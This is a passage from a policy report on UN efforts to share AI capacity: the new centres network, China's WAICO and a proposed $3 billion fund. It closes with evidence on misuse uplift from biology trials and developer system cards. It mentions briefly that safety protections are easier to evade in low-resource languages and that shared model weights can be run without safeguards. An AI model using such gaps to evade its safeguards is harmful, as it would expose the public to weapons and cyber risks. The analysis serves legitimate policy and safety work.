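The comparison with CERN is weak. CERN is built around shared machines, but the HLAB explicitly did not want its network to concentrate hardware, talent or data, and hoped it would help countries develop their own centres. It also proposed no treaty, no scale of contributions and no scientific committee to award machine time. The network resembles CERN only in that countries would work together across borders, which is valuable but does not produce a frontier model.

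Holger Hoos's worry that a distributed European institute might only rename existing programmes also applies to a UN network made up of existing centres. Such a network would add little unless members gained something they could not have arranged between themselves. The best test would be whether a researcher in Guinea can use a computer in Brazil or India that was previously closed to outsiders.

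### From the recommendation to Geneva

UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation, in September 2024. Guterres then issued a report on voluntary ways to finance AI capacity-building. According to the report, the basic infrastructure a country needs is secure data storage, energy, adequate computing power and a stable internet connection.

Saudi Arabia and Kenya took up the idea at an event during the 2025 General Assembly. According to Al Riyadh Daily's *Saudi Arabia, Kenya Call for Inclusive AI Capacity-Building at High-Level UNGA Event*, the UN's technology envoy invited governments to create centres and offered to link them in a UN-supported network. The organisers held their first planning meeting in person that November in Chennai, where the Indian Institute of Technology Madras became one of the first centres to join. At a second meeting,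 in Dakar in January 2026, about six centres adopted a cooperation framework.

The Global Network of Centers for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building opened on 5 July 2026 at the World Trade Organization's headquarters in Geneva. Its shorter name is the AI Capacity Development Network (AICDN).

Accounts of who led the work vary by country. Fudan University's *联合国支持的人工智能能力发展网络正式成立* (2026) credits the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies with promoting the network and says Fudan's centre in Shanghai led the preparations jointly with institutions from Senegal and India. The Saudi newspaper Okaz describes the network as the product of cooperation between two Saudi bodies and Kenya. Mehdi Snene, an adviser to the UN technology envoy, also began his account of the network's history with Saudi Arabia and Kenya, then moved on to India and Senegal.

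These accounts are consistent if Saudi Arabia and Kenya started the campaign and the other three did much of the later drafting. But *China attends launch of global AI capacity development network* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, focuses on China's support and Fudan's role as a founding member. Someone who read only the Chinese reports would probably overestimate China's part in starting the network.

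### Members and the role of governments

In February, Amit Shukla of India's foreign ministry named 14 countries that had nominated institutions, according to Digital Watch. Six were African (Senegal, Guinea, Kenya, Ethiopia, Rwanda and South Africa) and five were Asian (India, China, Vietnam, Kazakhstan and Saudi Arabia). The other three were Brazil, Slovakia, and Trinidad and Tobago.

*Global Network of Centers for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building* (2026), the English announcement from Fudan's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, says the network had grown to 19 countries and nearly 30 centres and organisations by the launch. It lists institutions from 12 countries, and the African Union, as signing the cooperation framework at the ceremony. Ten of those countries were on Shukla's list, while Cambodia and Germany were new. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *UN-promoted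 global AI network established in Geneva* (2026) reports that 19 countries and organisations signed that day. Either this figure refers to the whole membership, or Fudan's list of signatories is incomplete.

The UN's own figures are similar. Guterres said on 17 July that more than 20 countries had nominated centres, according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026), a reprint of a UN News report. In November he counted 27 centres in five regions, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). Neither Shukla's list nor Fudan's includes the United States, where the leading frontier developers are based.

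Snene called the network "member-state-led", and governments choose which institutions to put forward. Brazil chose two federal universities, in Pernambuco and Rio Grande do Sul. Tanzania's only member is the Nelson Mandela African Institution of Science and Technology in Arusha, according to The Citizen's *Tanzania enters Global AI network to drive digital transformation*. The newspaper reports that the network "selected" the institution, which suggests that somebody reviews the nominations, but it does not say who does or by what criteria.

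Government nomination has advantages, because a ministry knows which university has reliable electricity and staff who can teach, and is more likely to pay for a centre it chose. But a government can pass over a good university because its professors criticise the president. The HLAB's plan let such a university join through the nearest regional centre or an international organisation. The launch announcements do not mention this route, so the network may give governments more control than the HLAB intended.

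### Secretariat, rules and first projects

Fudan's centre led the planning of an interim secretariat and the drafting of detailed rules. It also contributed proposals on the network's charter, operating model and priority projects. Its announcement does not specify where the secretariat will be, how members will vote or how much money the network has. The UN News report of 17 July gives no budget either, though Guterres asked governments to support the network.

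For now, members are expected to contribute mainly what they already have. Each centre fills in an "offer sheet" listing services it can provide to the others, such as courses or expertise. In February, Ndiaye said the members were still settling the sheet's format. They were also planning training projects involving several countries and a blueprint showing countries without a centre how to build one.

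Fudan University lists the next steps as a shared curriculum, wider use of open computing and open data, and academic exchanges. Maulilio Kipanyula, who heads the Tanzanian institution, gives a similar account in The Citizen, mentioning student exchanges, summer schools, competitions, joint methods for evaluating AI systems, and cooperation on open-source software and open AI systems.

The lack of detailed rules matters little while members mostly exchange courses, because adding a student to an online class doesn't deprive the others. But two teams cannot use the same chip at the same time, so if the network starts allocating scarce compute, it will need published criteria for choosing between applicants and someone to hear complaints. Members would do well to settle both before the secretariat becomes permanent.

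### What a researcher can get

The network offers training, contacts with other centres and cooperation on open systems, and it aims to make compute easier to obtain. Its announced plans do not include a frontier model, and nobody has said how many chips it will share.

Its members also run programmes of their own, some of which began before the network opened.

| Offer | Who provides it | What people receive | Who can take part |
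|---|---|---|---|
| Women Elevate | A UNESCO-backed centre in Saudi Arabia | 26 hours of online AI training, with mentors and a Microsoft certificate | Women; graduates come from more than 86 countries |
| ITEC | The Indian government | About 10,000 funded places a year on courses in India, some of them on AI | Mainly officials from partner countries |
| Exchanges and summer schools | The network's centres | Teaching and research visits, still at the planning stage | Students and researchers, probably through their own centre |
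| Shared compute | Centres willing to offer it | Time on their machines | No published rule |

Abdurrahman Habib, who leads the Saudi centre, told the session in India that 29,000 women had registered for Women Elevate, 6,000 had done the course and more than 89% of students finished. Since 6,000 is about a fifth of those registered, the 89% must refer to women who had a place and whose course had ended. That is still a good completion rate for an online course of five or six weeks. The certificate covers the basics of AI, so it would help a civil servant more than a virologist.

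The network seems to have no single application form for researchers. Someone who wants more than an open course would have to approach a member centre, normally the one in their own country, and that centre would decide whether to help. A researcher whose country has no centre would need a foreign one to agree to help. Anthropic publishes the criteria and target times for its Cyber Verification Program, so its applicants may currently know more about the process than applicants to the UN-supported network do.

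The cattle-vaccine laboratory could ask its national centre to train a biologist in AI methods and find a partner with experience of livestock diseases. The laboratory might then adapt an open scientific model to its own virus data, using a few borrowed chips. It would keep its data and learn to do the next project itself, but it would not gain the general abilities of Mythos. If the government had nominated a business school in the capital as the national centre, the laboratory might get little useful help.

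Even modest sharing could support many projects of this size. If each of the 27 centres had 100 suitable chips and lent them out for a tenth of the time, together they would provide about 2.4 million chip-hours a year. If a team needed 500 chip-hours to adapt a small model, that would be enough for about 4,700 teams. It would still be far too little to train a frontier model, and only slightly more than 2% of what the seven founders of the European Future AI Initiative are considering for their laboratory.

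### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters. Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body* lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the signatories, as well as ten African and twelve Asian countries.

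WAICO is separate from the UN network, although Guterres attended the signing of WAICO's agreement, which endorses the purposes of the UN Charter. WAICO is an intergovernmental organisation, while the network links universities and research centres that governments have nominated. Brazil and Ethiopia take part in both.

According to Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026), WAICO's main aim is to promote cooperation and global governance so that AI is beneficial, safe and fair. Neither Xinhua nor Reuters reports any right for members to use Chinese models, chips or data centres. They also do not say whether the agreement needs ratification before it takes effect, as treaties of this kind often do. Ethiopia's membership therefore gives its researchers no definite form of access yet.

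That could change quickly, because China, WAICO's host, has frontier developers and the UN does not. China could offer members cheap queries, computing time or help running open-weight models. Members would then have an alternative to American suppliers, which could help them if Washington again shut foreigners out of a model. But they would depend on Beijing in much the same way, unless the agreement limited China's power to withdraw the service.

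### Do countries need a frontier model?

In 2025 the General Assembly carried out the HLAB's first recommendation by creating the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has 40 members according to the United Nations. In November 2026 the panel published a brief on capacity-building. The brief describes how a country can benefit from AI by using existing systems, running or adapting open models, or building its own. The choice should depend on the problem and the country's resources and priorities.

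Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) quotes the panel as saying that the "macro-level productivity gains of frontier models remain uncertain". By contrast, AI applications designed for particular tasks in health and agriculture already have documented benefits, according to the UN Innovation Network's summary of the *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*.

This is good evidence that a country can do useful things without a frontier model, but not that it loses nothing by going without one. A model that recognises crop disease from photographs can be just as helpful to a farmer even if it can't prove theorems. But a power company defending its network needs the best available tool for finding software flaws, because an attacker may have it too. The mathematicians who want public access to frontier AI have the same problem, because their competitors inside the companies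 may have better tools than they do.

The panel also suggested that countries could avoid many of AI's risks by building narrower systems or adapting open models while they prepared for wider use. This would work for some risks, such as a ministry relying on a powerful system it does not understand. But a country that does not use frontier models can still suffer a cyberattack carried out with one.

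Access to a frontier model can be less useful than expected. The panel found large gaps in how well AI systems perform in many underrepresented languages. In some languages with little digital text, users can also get round safety protections more easily. A health service that tested a chatbot only in English could therefore give patients who speak other languages worse advice and weaker safeguards than it expected. The panel recommends tests developed with native speakers. The network's centres could write and share such tests without owning a large computer.

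Balaraman Ravindran of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras sits on the panel and also represents India's first centre in the network, so he has an interest in a conclusion that favours local training. He is one of 40 members, though, and the evidence on languages does not depend on his view. At the session in India, he argued that most people need to be able to use AI in their own work more than they need to be able to do AI research.

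According to Xinhua, the panel considers data the most reusable investment a country can make in AI and the one that currently attracts the least money. A carefully checked set of medical conversations in Amharic could improve one model this year and a better one in three years, after today's chips are out of date. The panel thinks countries can adapt language models at modest cost by combining such data with open models and rented compute. Someone still has to pay the doctors and translators who check the data, and offer sheets alone will not raise that money.

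## The proposed Global Fund for AI

The centres in the UN network can share only what they already have. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI (HLAB) also proposed a Global Fund for AI, the fifth of its seven recommendations, to pay for what the poorest countries lack. UN Secretary-General António Guterres published a design for the fund in July 2025 and announced a $3 billion target in February 2026, but the fund had not opened by December 2026.

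### Why a separate fund

The fund would help pay for the "floor under the AI divide" that the HLAB wanted. A country that reached this minimum would still be behind the United States, but it could judge what AI might do for its development, adapt or build models for local needs, and join international projects.

The design comes from the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), a report that Guterres submitted to the General Assembly. It argues that the UN's existing pooled funds are a poor fit because they have little expertise in AI, struggle to raise private money, and do not always pay governments or other bodies outside the UN.

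Regional funds also leave gaps. An African AI summit resolved in early 2025 to create a $60 billion fund, twenty times the UN's target. Even if it covered all 54 African countries, 48 vulnerable states elsewhere might still get nothing. Several of the funds announced around that time had no clear source of money.

Wendy Hall, a member of the HLAB, compared the fund with climate policy, according to *UN wants global AI fund to help developing nations adapt to tech*. She said developed nations had dealt with climate change in a way that left the global South unable to do the same, and she feared this would happen again with AI. Climate policy also shows the risk of relying on promises. Rich countries promised poorer ones $100 billion a year in climate finance by 2020 but, by the OECD's count, first reached that sum in 2022.

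### Five tiers of AI maturity

Guterres's report sorts countries into five tiers by their computing power, data, skilled workers, national strategy, international cooperation and digital economy.

| Tier | Typical situation | Likely source of money |
|---|---|---|
| 0: AI nascent | No AI strategy, or no clear plan to carry it out; unreliable power and internet; very few experts | National budgets, philanthropy and aid |
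| 1: AI experimenters | Often a strategy; basic computing in universities or government; pilot projects | National budgets, philanthropy and aid |
| 2: AI ready | National data centres or mid-sized clusters; stronger universities; some start-ups | Philanthropy, development banks and private partners together |
| 3: AI-enabled | National computing platforms and advanced cloud services; stable power; wide use of AI | Philanthropy, development banks and private partners together |
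| 4: AI developers | Large domestic compute; companies that train foundation models | Private shareholders and lenders |

The fund would concentrate on tier 0 countries and include tier 1 countries "as appropriate". Investors fund little in these countries because they expect the returns to be too low. Most would be least developed countries, landlocked developing countries or small island states. In 2024, 84% of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy, compared with 59% of all UN members.

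To leave tier 0, a country would need a "minimum irreducible capacity" in computing, data, skills and the reuse of existing models. It would also need a national strategy with a timetable, and a national AI centre to train people, manage shared machines and find out what hospitals, farms and schools need. That centre could presumably join the UN network.

Guterres's report describes the tiers without numerical limits and does not specify who would assign countries to them. Many countries would fit two or three tiers. For example, a country might have good mathematicians and a published strategy but electricity for only half the day. An assessor who cared most about skills would put it in tier 1, while one who cared most about infrastructure would put it in tier 0.

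The classification might also give governments a reason to appear less advanced than they are. A government that reached tier 1 could lose its priority for support, even though private investors would still be reluctant to lend to it. The fund could reduce this incentive by promising each country several years of support in advance, whatever tier it reached during that time.

### From a national plan to a payment

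The report bases the rest of the allocation process on the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which has paid out more than $65 billion since 2002 and works in over 100 countries. Suppose the laboratory that wants a cattle vaccine is in a tier 0 country and needs a small cluster of chips.

The laboratory would first have to persuade its government's national coordinating body to include livestock research in its plan for the country's AI capacity. Independent technical panels would then assess the plan, considering the needs of particular sectors, such as agriculture, separately.

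A steering committee of representatives from donors, UN agencies, recipient countries and other groups would guide the fund's decisions. An administrative agent would run the fund and make the payments. A separate advisory group would let small donors and civil society comment. Each year the fund would publish a report on what its grants had achieved.

A country might receive money from the fund in stages, as countries do from the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria. It would get each new payment after reaching an agreed milestone, such as training a set number of specialists or installing a minimum amount of compute. The UN's report offers staged payments as an option and also recommends ordinary grants, which let a tier 0 country plan ahead because the money does not depend on early results.

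Payment by results makes it harder for a government to take the money and do nothing, but it suits AI less well than medicine. A health fund can count the people who receive treatment, while an AI fund can count the people who finish a course, which does not show whether any of them can use what they learned. National strategies are an even weaker measure. The UN's report praises a German training scheme because over 87% of its graduates "have implemented national AI strategies within 18 months". A country has only one national strategy, so the figure may count several officials for the same document, and it does not show whether the document changed anything.

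Strict milestones could also hurt the countries the fund is meant to help. A ministry with three computer scientists may miss its target if one of them takes a job abroad. The fund could pay for the first year or two with an ordinary grant and attach milestones only to later payments, once the country has staff who can reasonably be expected to meet them.

### What $3 billion would buy

In July 2025 the United Nations estimated that an initial $1–3 billion could help "a cohort of countries" move from tier 0 to tier 1 over two to four years, and help some move towards tier 2. The following February Guterres chose the top of that range as his target. In *Secretary-General's remarks at the AI Impact Summit Opening Ceremony*, he called $3 billion less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue. That is true of a company with more than $300 billion in annual revenue, such as Amazon, but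 not of most technology companies.

The UN counts 92 member states as least developed, landlocked developing or small island developing countries. If they shared $3 billion equally, each would get about $33 million, or roughly $8 million a year for four years. The bottom of the range, $1 billion, would give each about $11 million in total.

Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion that year, mostly in AI infrastructure. The whole fund would be about 0.4% of that sum. Guterres made a similar comparison in July 2026, when he put private investment in AI infrastructure in 2025 at nearly half a trillion dollars and called public investment in developing countries' AI capacity "a rounding error" (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*).

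The equal split is only an illustration, because the fund would pay for approved plans and no country would be entitled to a share. If the first cohort had 30 countries, each could receive $100 million. The 92 states are also an imperfect guide to who would qualify. They include Singapore, which has a strong AI sector but is on the UN's list of small island developing states, and leave out Nigeria and Kenya.

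An equal split would also give Tuvalu, with about 11,000 people, $3,000 per resident, and Ethiopia, with about 130 million, 25 cents per resident. But the UN expects the minimum capacity to be "of similar scale" everywhere at first. A national centre needs a director, some engineers and a reliable power supply whether it serves a million people or fifty million. Fairly equal first grants would therefore make sense, as long as later grants depended more on population.

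Even $33 million would buy a useful amount of compute. A country that spent a third of it on AI chips, at an assumed $40,000 each including servers and networking, would get about 275. A university could use them to adapt open models for crop diseases or local languages. But if all 92 countries did the same, their combined 25,000 or so chips would have only about 2% of the computing power in the American clusters that Epoch AI had counted by October 2025.

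The fund could not build a frontier model. The Oxford blueprint for middle powers put the cost of a leading training run at $1.1 billion in 2026. The fund's full $3 billion would pay for fewer than three such runs and leave nothing for staff, data or training courses.

### Who would benefit within a country

The fund would decide which countries to support, and national bodies would then choose the researchers. Guterres's report calls this national ownership. One advantage is that a ministry of agriculture knows better than a committee in New York or Geneva which cattle disease does the most damage. Another is that a country is more likely to maintain machines it asked for.

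The cattle laboratory could not apply by itself. If the national plan gave all the compute to a tax office, the international panels might judge the plan sound without ever hearing about the laboratory. The fund could require each plan to reserve some machine time for researchers, publish the rules for getting it and name someone to hear complaints. The UN's report contains no such requirement, though it says that both the public and private sectors should have access to a country's basic compute.

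CCG and GNI (2026), two civil society organisations, urged the UN to set aside money for AI capacity-building with civic groups as well as governments. That would help a university or charity that is out of favour with its government. The government might then refuse to cooperate with the fund, so this money would probably have to remain a small part of the fund's total.

The fund would mostly support access to compute, data and open models. Guterres's report points out that licences for companies' models can be expensive, and that local developers can save time and money by adapting shared models. It includes no plan to negotiate access to frontier models and says little about misuse.

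A government might still do better to buy access to a commercial AI service. At $20 a month, $33 million would pay for a year's subscription for about 137,000 people. They could be using a much more capable model within days, without a data centre. After a year, however, the country would have no machines or new data, and it would still depend on a foreign company.

Subscriptions suit teachers and civil servants who need general help in a widely spoken language, while owning some compute suits a hospital with private records or a research team that wants to train a model on its own data. Tier 0 countries probably need some of both, and the UN's report suggests combining a small amount of local compute with cloud services. Money from the fund would not guarantee access to a restricted model such as Anthropic's Mythos, because the company and the US government decide who may use it.

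### Gifts in kind

The HLAB wanted the fund to collect non-cash help, and Guterres's report describes a matching service for this. A country would ask for something it lacked, such as computing credits, a training course or a dataset in one of its languages, and the service would look for a company, university or government willing to provide it. Countries in tiers 2 and 3 could also use the service, although poorer countries would have priority for grants.

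Sharing data can help recipients a great deal while requiring little from the giver, because data, unlike computing time, is not used up when another researcher uses it. For example, UK Biobank provides curated medical records to 30,000 researchers around the world while protecting patients' privacy.

Computing credits are less generous than their stated value suggests. A cloud company normally values them at the price it charges customers, which can be well above its cost of running a machine that would otherwise sit idle. The credits also expire, and a laboratory that has built its software around one company's tools must then pay full price or spend months moving to another provider.

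The terms in Guterres's report would encourage this. Companies would offer services at cost or below the market price "in exchange for access to emerging markets and talent pools", which would bring them future customers and recruits. A company that trained fifty engineers in Malawi and hired the best ten for its London office would benefit, but the fund is supposed to limit the loss of skilled workers. Donors could reasonably agree to let people move their data and software to another supplier, and should not count credits towards the $3 billion at full price.

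### A forum for funders

The report's last component is a platform where governments, foundations and development banks would coordinate their spending. They would meet every quarter to share their plans before committing money. The platform would set common goals, list investment-ready projects, develop shared measures of results and publish an annual report on AI capacity-building. It would not hand out money, and each funder would still make its own decisions.

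The platform would prevent some waste. Without it, three donors might each pay for a training centre in the same capital while a neighbouring country got none. The UN's report cites climate finance, where many separate green funds have been hard to coordinate. The platform is also the easiest component to start, because it needs a small staff and some willing donors instead of billions of dollars. But donors often announce projects to get credit for them, and a platform without power over their money could not make them choose a less visible country.

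### Voluntary ways to raise the money

Governments and philanthropies would provide most of the fund's money. Guterres's report adds several ideas for raising more, all voluntary.

The most ambitious funding proposal would ask large technology platforms to donate 0.01–0.05% of the value of certain transactions. The UN's report does not define which transactions would count. A company with $400 billion in annual sales would give between $40 million and $200 million a year if all its sales counted. Five companies of that size would raise $3 billion in three years at the higher rate, or in fifteen years at the lower one.

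The idea's precedents are less encouraging than they appear. Unitaid, a global health agency, has received more than $2.5 billion since 2006 from a charge on airline tickets. At that rate, about $130 million a year, the AI fund would take more than two decades to reach its target. More importantly, France and other governments collected the charge as a compulsory levy, while a technology company could refuse to pay into the AI fund and still benefit from any new customers the fund created. The report also suggests donations from cryptocurrency exchanges, which could also refuse and probably have less stable incomes.

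A second idea is to issue bonds like those that finance Gavi, the vaccine alliance. Donor governments make legally binding pledges to pay over 10 to 20 years. The World Bank then sells bonds backed by those pledges, so Gavi gets the money at once and the donors repay the investors later. The method nearly doubled Gavi's funding in its first five years.

The bonds make money available sooner, but the AI fund would still need governments to pledge it. The UN's report recommends the bonds for data centres, but AI chips last only about four years, so donors could still be paying in 2045 for machines that a country had thrown away in 2031. Long-lasting investments such as buildings, power lines and university departments would be much better uses for the borrowed money.

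A third idea is debt relief. If Zambia owed another government $50 million, the lender could cancel the debt on condition that Zambia spent the same amount on AI capacity. The money would stay in the country, and the lender would not have to provide new money. But if Zambia could not have repaid the debt anyway, it would have to fund AI with money it might need more urgently for clinics. Relief would also depend on who owes money to whom, which has little to do with a country's need for AI.

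Development banks could add loans to the fund's grants, and public money could reduce the risk for private investors in local AI companies. Both methods require projects that earn enough to repay lenders or investors. Guterres's report acknowledges that private co-financing will probably work only once a country has the minimum capacity. Tier 0 countries would therefore depend almost entirely on grants.

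### Donors' influence

Donors to a voluntary fund can leave. If a government supplied $600 million of the $3 billion and threatened to withdraw, the others would have to listen even if it had only one of the twenty seats on the steering committee. It could use that threat to favour its allies, insist on its own companies' products or block support for a country that had signed China's AI cooperation agreement.

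The design includes some safeguards, with technical panels judging proposals independently, recipients sitting on the committee, and the fund publishing contributions and decisions. The advisory group should work "without undue preponderance of commercial interests". However, Guterres's report does not set the voting rules, the method of appointing the panels or the number of seats for each group, so a committee with twelve donors and two recipients would fit its description.

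The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria has a stronger voting rule. If its board cannot reach consensus, a decision needs two-thirds of the donor group, which includes foundations and companies, and two-thirds of a second group made up of recipient governments and civil society, so either group can block a decision. The AI fund could copy this rule and also bar companies that sell cloud services or chips from voting on grants that might pay for their products.

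Another safeguard would be to limit earmarking, where donors give money for only one country or purpose. CCG and GNI suggest learning from the UN Development Programme, which combines core funding with contributions to particular projects and pooled funds. Requiring at least half of each donor's gift to go into the common pool would leave most decisions to the committee. This might discourage some donors, but a fund made up entirely of earmarked gifts would do little that those donors could not do alone.

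The fund's financial reporting should also be stricter. According to Guterres's report, the fund would publish its spending "in the aggregate". Outsiders could see who gave money and which proposals won, but might not be able to tell how much of a grant went to a university and how much to consultants. Publishing accounts for each grant would help recipients as much as donors.

### Status in December 2026

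The General Assembly has asked for ideas for financing AI capacity but has not created the fund. In the Global Digital Compact of 2024, member states requested "innovative voluntary financing options" that took the HLAB's proposal into account. *Objective 5.9*, a United Nations page that tracks the Compact, marks the submission of Guterres's report as a completed milestone. A government could therefore have done everything it agreed to in that passage without supporting a fund.

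The Assembly moved faster on the HLAB's other ideas. In August 2025 it created the scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance (dpa-AFX, 2026). The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) includes access to AI applications and skills in high-performance computing for developing countries among the Dialogue's topics, but discussing them does not commit anyone to pay for them.

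In a September 2025 speech, *Secretary-General's remarks at High-level Multi-Stakeholder Informal Meeting to Launch the Global Dialogue*, Guterres promised to consult governments and potential funders soon. When he announced the $3 billion target five months later, he described himself as "encouraged by the General Assembly", which overstates the Assembly's request for options. On 6 July 2026 he said he would shortly submit recommendations for the fund to the Assembly, and on 17 July he was still promising them soon, according to Global Issues. It is unclear whether he has submitted them since.

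No government, company or foundation appears to have publicly pledged money to the fund, though governments were interested in AI by then. AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in the Assembly's general debate that September, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

Before the AI safety summit in Barbados on 23 November, HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados* reported that the organisers expected pledges but no negotiated agreement. The summit's final statement urged governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the global South, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The statement did not announce a sum for the fund, which WAM described that day as a proposal by Guterres.

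Participants in Barbados also suggested that countries share regional pools of AI chips, which could improve the fund's design. Barbados, with fewer than 300,000 people, would struggle to make full use of 275 chips. If twelve small states each paid for that many, they could share 3,300, and one country's researchers could use the whole cluster when the others needed little. The states would have to agree on a host country and on whose jobs ran first, and the host government could cut off the others' access in a dispute.

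Neither the United States nor China appears to have taken a public position on the fund. According to the Center on International Cooperation, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September that talks between countries about AI must not turn into global governance. A fund that bought chips and paid teachers would not regulate anyone, and American companies would probably sell many of the chips. But the HLAB also hoped the fund would spread common approaches to governing AI, which could make the US government suspicious of it.

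China supports the UN's work on AI capacity and has nominated institutions to the network. But it may not make a large contribution to the fund, because it would gain more influence by spending the money through its own World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai than by sharing a committee with many other donors.

Guterres, the fund's main advocate, leaves office at the end of December 2026, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. His successor will inherit a detailed design and a $3 billion target, but no money. Starting with the funders' platform and a few hundred million dollars for ten or fifteen countries would be more realistic than waiting for the full amount. It would also test whether the milestones and national plans worked before donors committed more.

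## Would the proposals prevent misuse?

Shared access to a frontier model might help someone build a weapon, while a fund that pays for courses and a few hundred chips is unlikely to. Biology is probably the most worrying field, because an infectious disease can spread far beyond the place where somebody releases it. How strict a sharing scheme needs to be depends largely on uplift, which is how much more an AI system helps a person do a task than other available tools would.

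### Uplift for beginners

The best evidence about beginners comes from a trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the trial, 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had to work out the methods themselves. The virus they tried to produce is a common tool in gene therapy and is not known to cause disease.

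The trial randomly assigned 77 people to a group with access to the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and 76 to a group with access to only the internet. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group had produced them. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). A difference of one person could easily be chance, so the trial provides no evidence that AI helped beginners finish the work.

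The AI group did make somewhat better progress along the way. It had a 68.8% success rate at growing cells, against 55.3% for the others, and succeeded about six days sooner. It also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success at a typical one about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range is 0.74 to 2.62, where a value below 1 would mean that AI made success less likely.

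With so few finishers, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. Given the actual numbers, they calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The conditions were also easier than those of a real attack in some ways and harder in others. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, steps that would stop many attackers early. But they received only four hours of training and could use AI for only four hours a day, while a determined attacker could spend far longer. The models ran without safety classifiers, so blocked requests probably do not explain the weak result. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate, partly because models have improved since.

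Whether better models would change the result depends on why people failed. If they lacked hands-on skill, a better model might not help much, and both groups did rate YouTube as more useful than any single AI model. But an analysis of the participants' conversations by the non-profit SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, summarised in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*, found that the models often gave wrong advice. Developers can fix wrong advice, so the study's result is less reassuring than it looks.

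Beginners gained much more from AI when they worked only on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The beginners with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores.

One of the hardest tests of this kind involves troubleshooting virology experiments. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, experts scored 22% on average, beginners with AI scored 28%, and recent models working alone scored 55–61%. Beginners therefore got much less help from the models than the models could provide. Better software might close some of that gap, though a correct answer is far from enough to make an experiment work.

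### Uplift for skilled people

Most of the proposals would serve trained researchers and governments, so a trial with undergraduates is weak evidence of what those users could do. The main public evidence about such users comes from system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with their models.

Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for new ones. Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1. It judged that the model had not reached CB-2, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

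Anthropic explains that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. A government or company that received the weights under an international sharing agreement could run the model without any safeguards.

Less powerful models also need safeguards. Anthropic treated Opus 5, released in July, as having CB-1 capabilities too. Opus 5 answers most of the biology requests that Fable 5.2 blocks, so sending users to it reduces the danger without removing it. Anthropic was uncertain about the smaller Sonnet 5, but judged that it would give limited help to people who could not otherwise develop such weapons.

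Cybersecurity risk is easier to demonstrate, because testers can safely watch a model break into a practice system. OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach Critical, the top cybersecurity level in its safety framework. Anthropic reported that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 had the strongest cyber abilities of any models it had released. A scheme that screened only for biological risks would therefore miss a risk that both companies already take seriously.

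Developers wrote all these assessments about their own products, and they can benefit from either result, since a finding of low risk lets them sell a model more widely and a finding of high risk can make it sound impressive. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, found that Anthropic's judgement about new weapons rested mostly on exercises in which people sought the model's help and its strategic or technical advice wasn't good enough. Such exercises are realistic, but their results depend on the participants' skill and how long they try. As far as MCNAIR knew, the newest automated test for CB-2 dated from May, about three months before Mythos 5.1 launched.

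Experts still disagree about how worried to be about AI-assisted biological attacks. David Manheim, who founded a research group on long-term risks, points out in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that terrorism is rare and that most people don't want to commit it. People who do want to seldom have the expertise and money for a biological attack. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, fears that AI will supply the expertise. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, thinks today's chatbots have had a fairly limited effect on the risk, according to a Greek account on enikos.gr of a *New York Times* analysis. He is more concerned about models trained directly on genetic data.

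The evidence supports treating a skilled, well-funded team as a real danger, but it has not shown that a lone beginner with a chatbot is one. This makes shared access harder to design, because the people who could do the most harm have much the same training and equipment as the people the scheme is meant to help.

### What the proposals say about misuse

The European blueprint from the Centre for Future Generations would put most of its detailed rules into a Safety and Security Framework, building on those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The framework would specify in advance which model abilities trigger stricter rules. For example, a model with enough skill in synthetic biology might require closer monitoring and better protection against theft.

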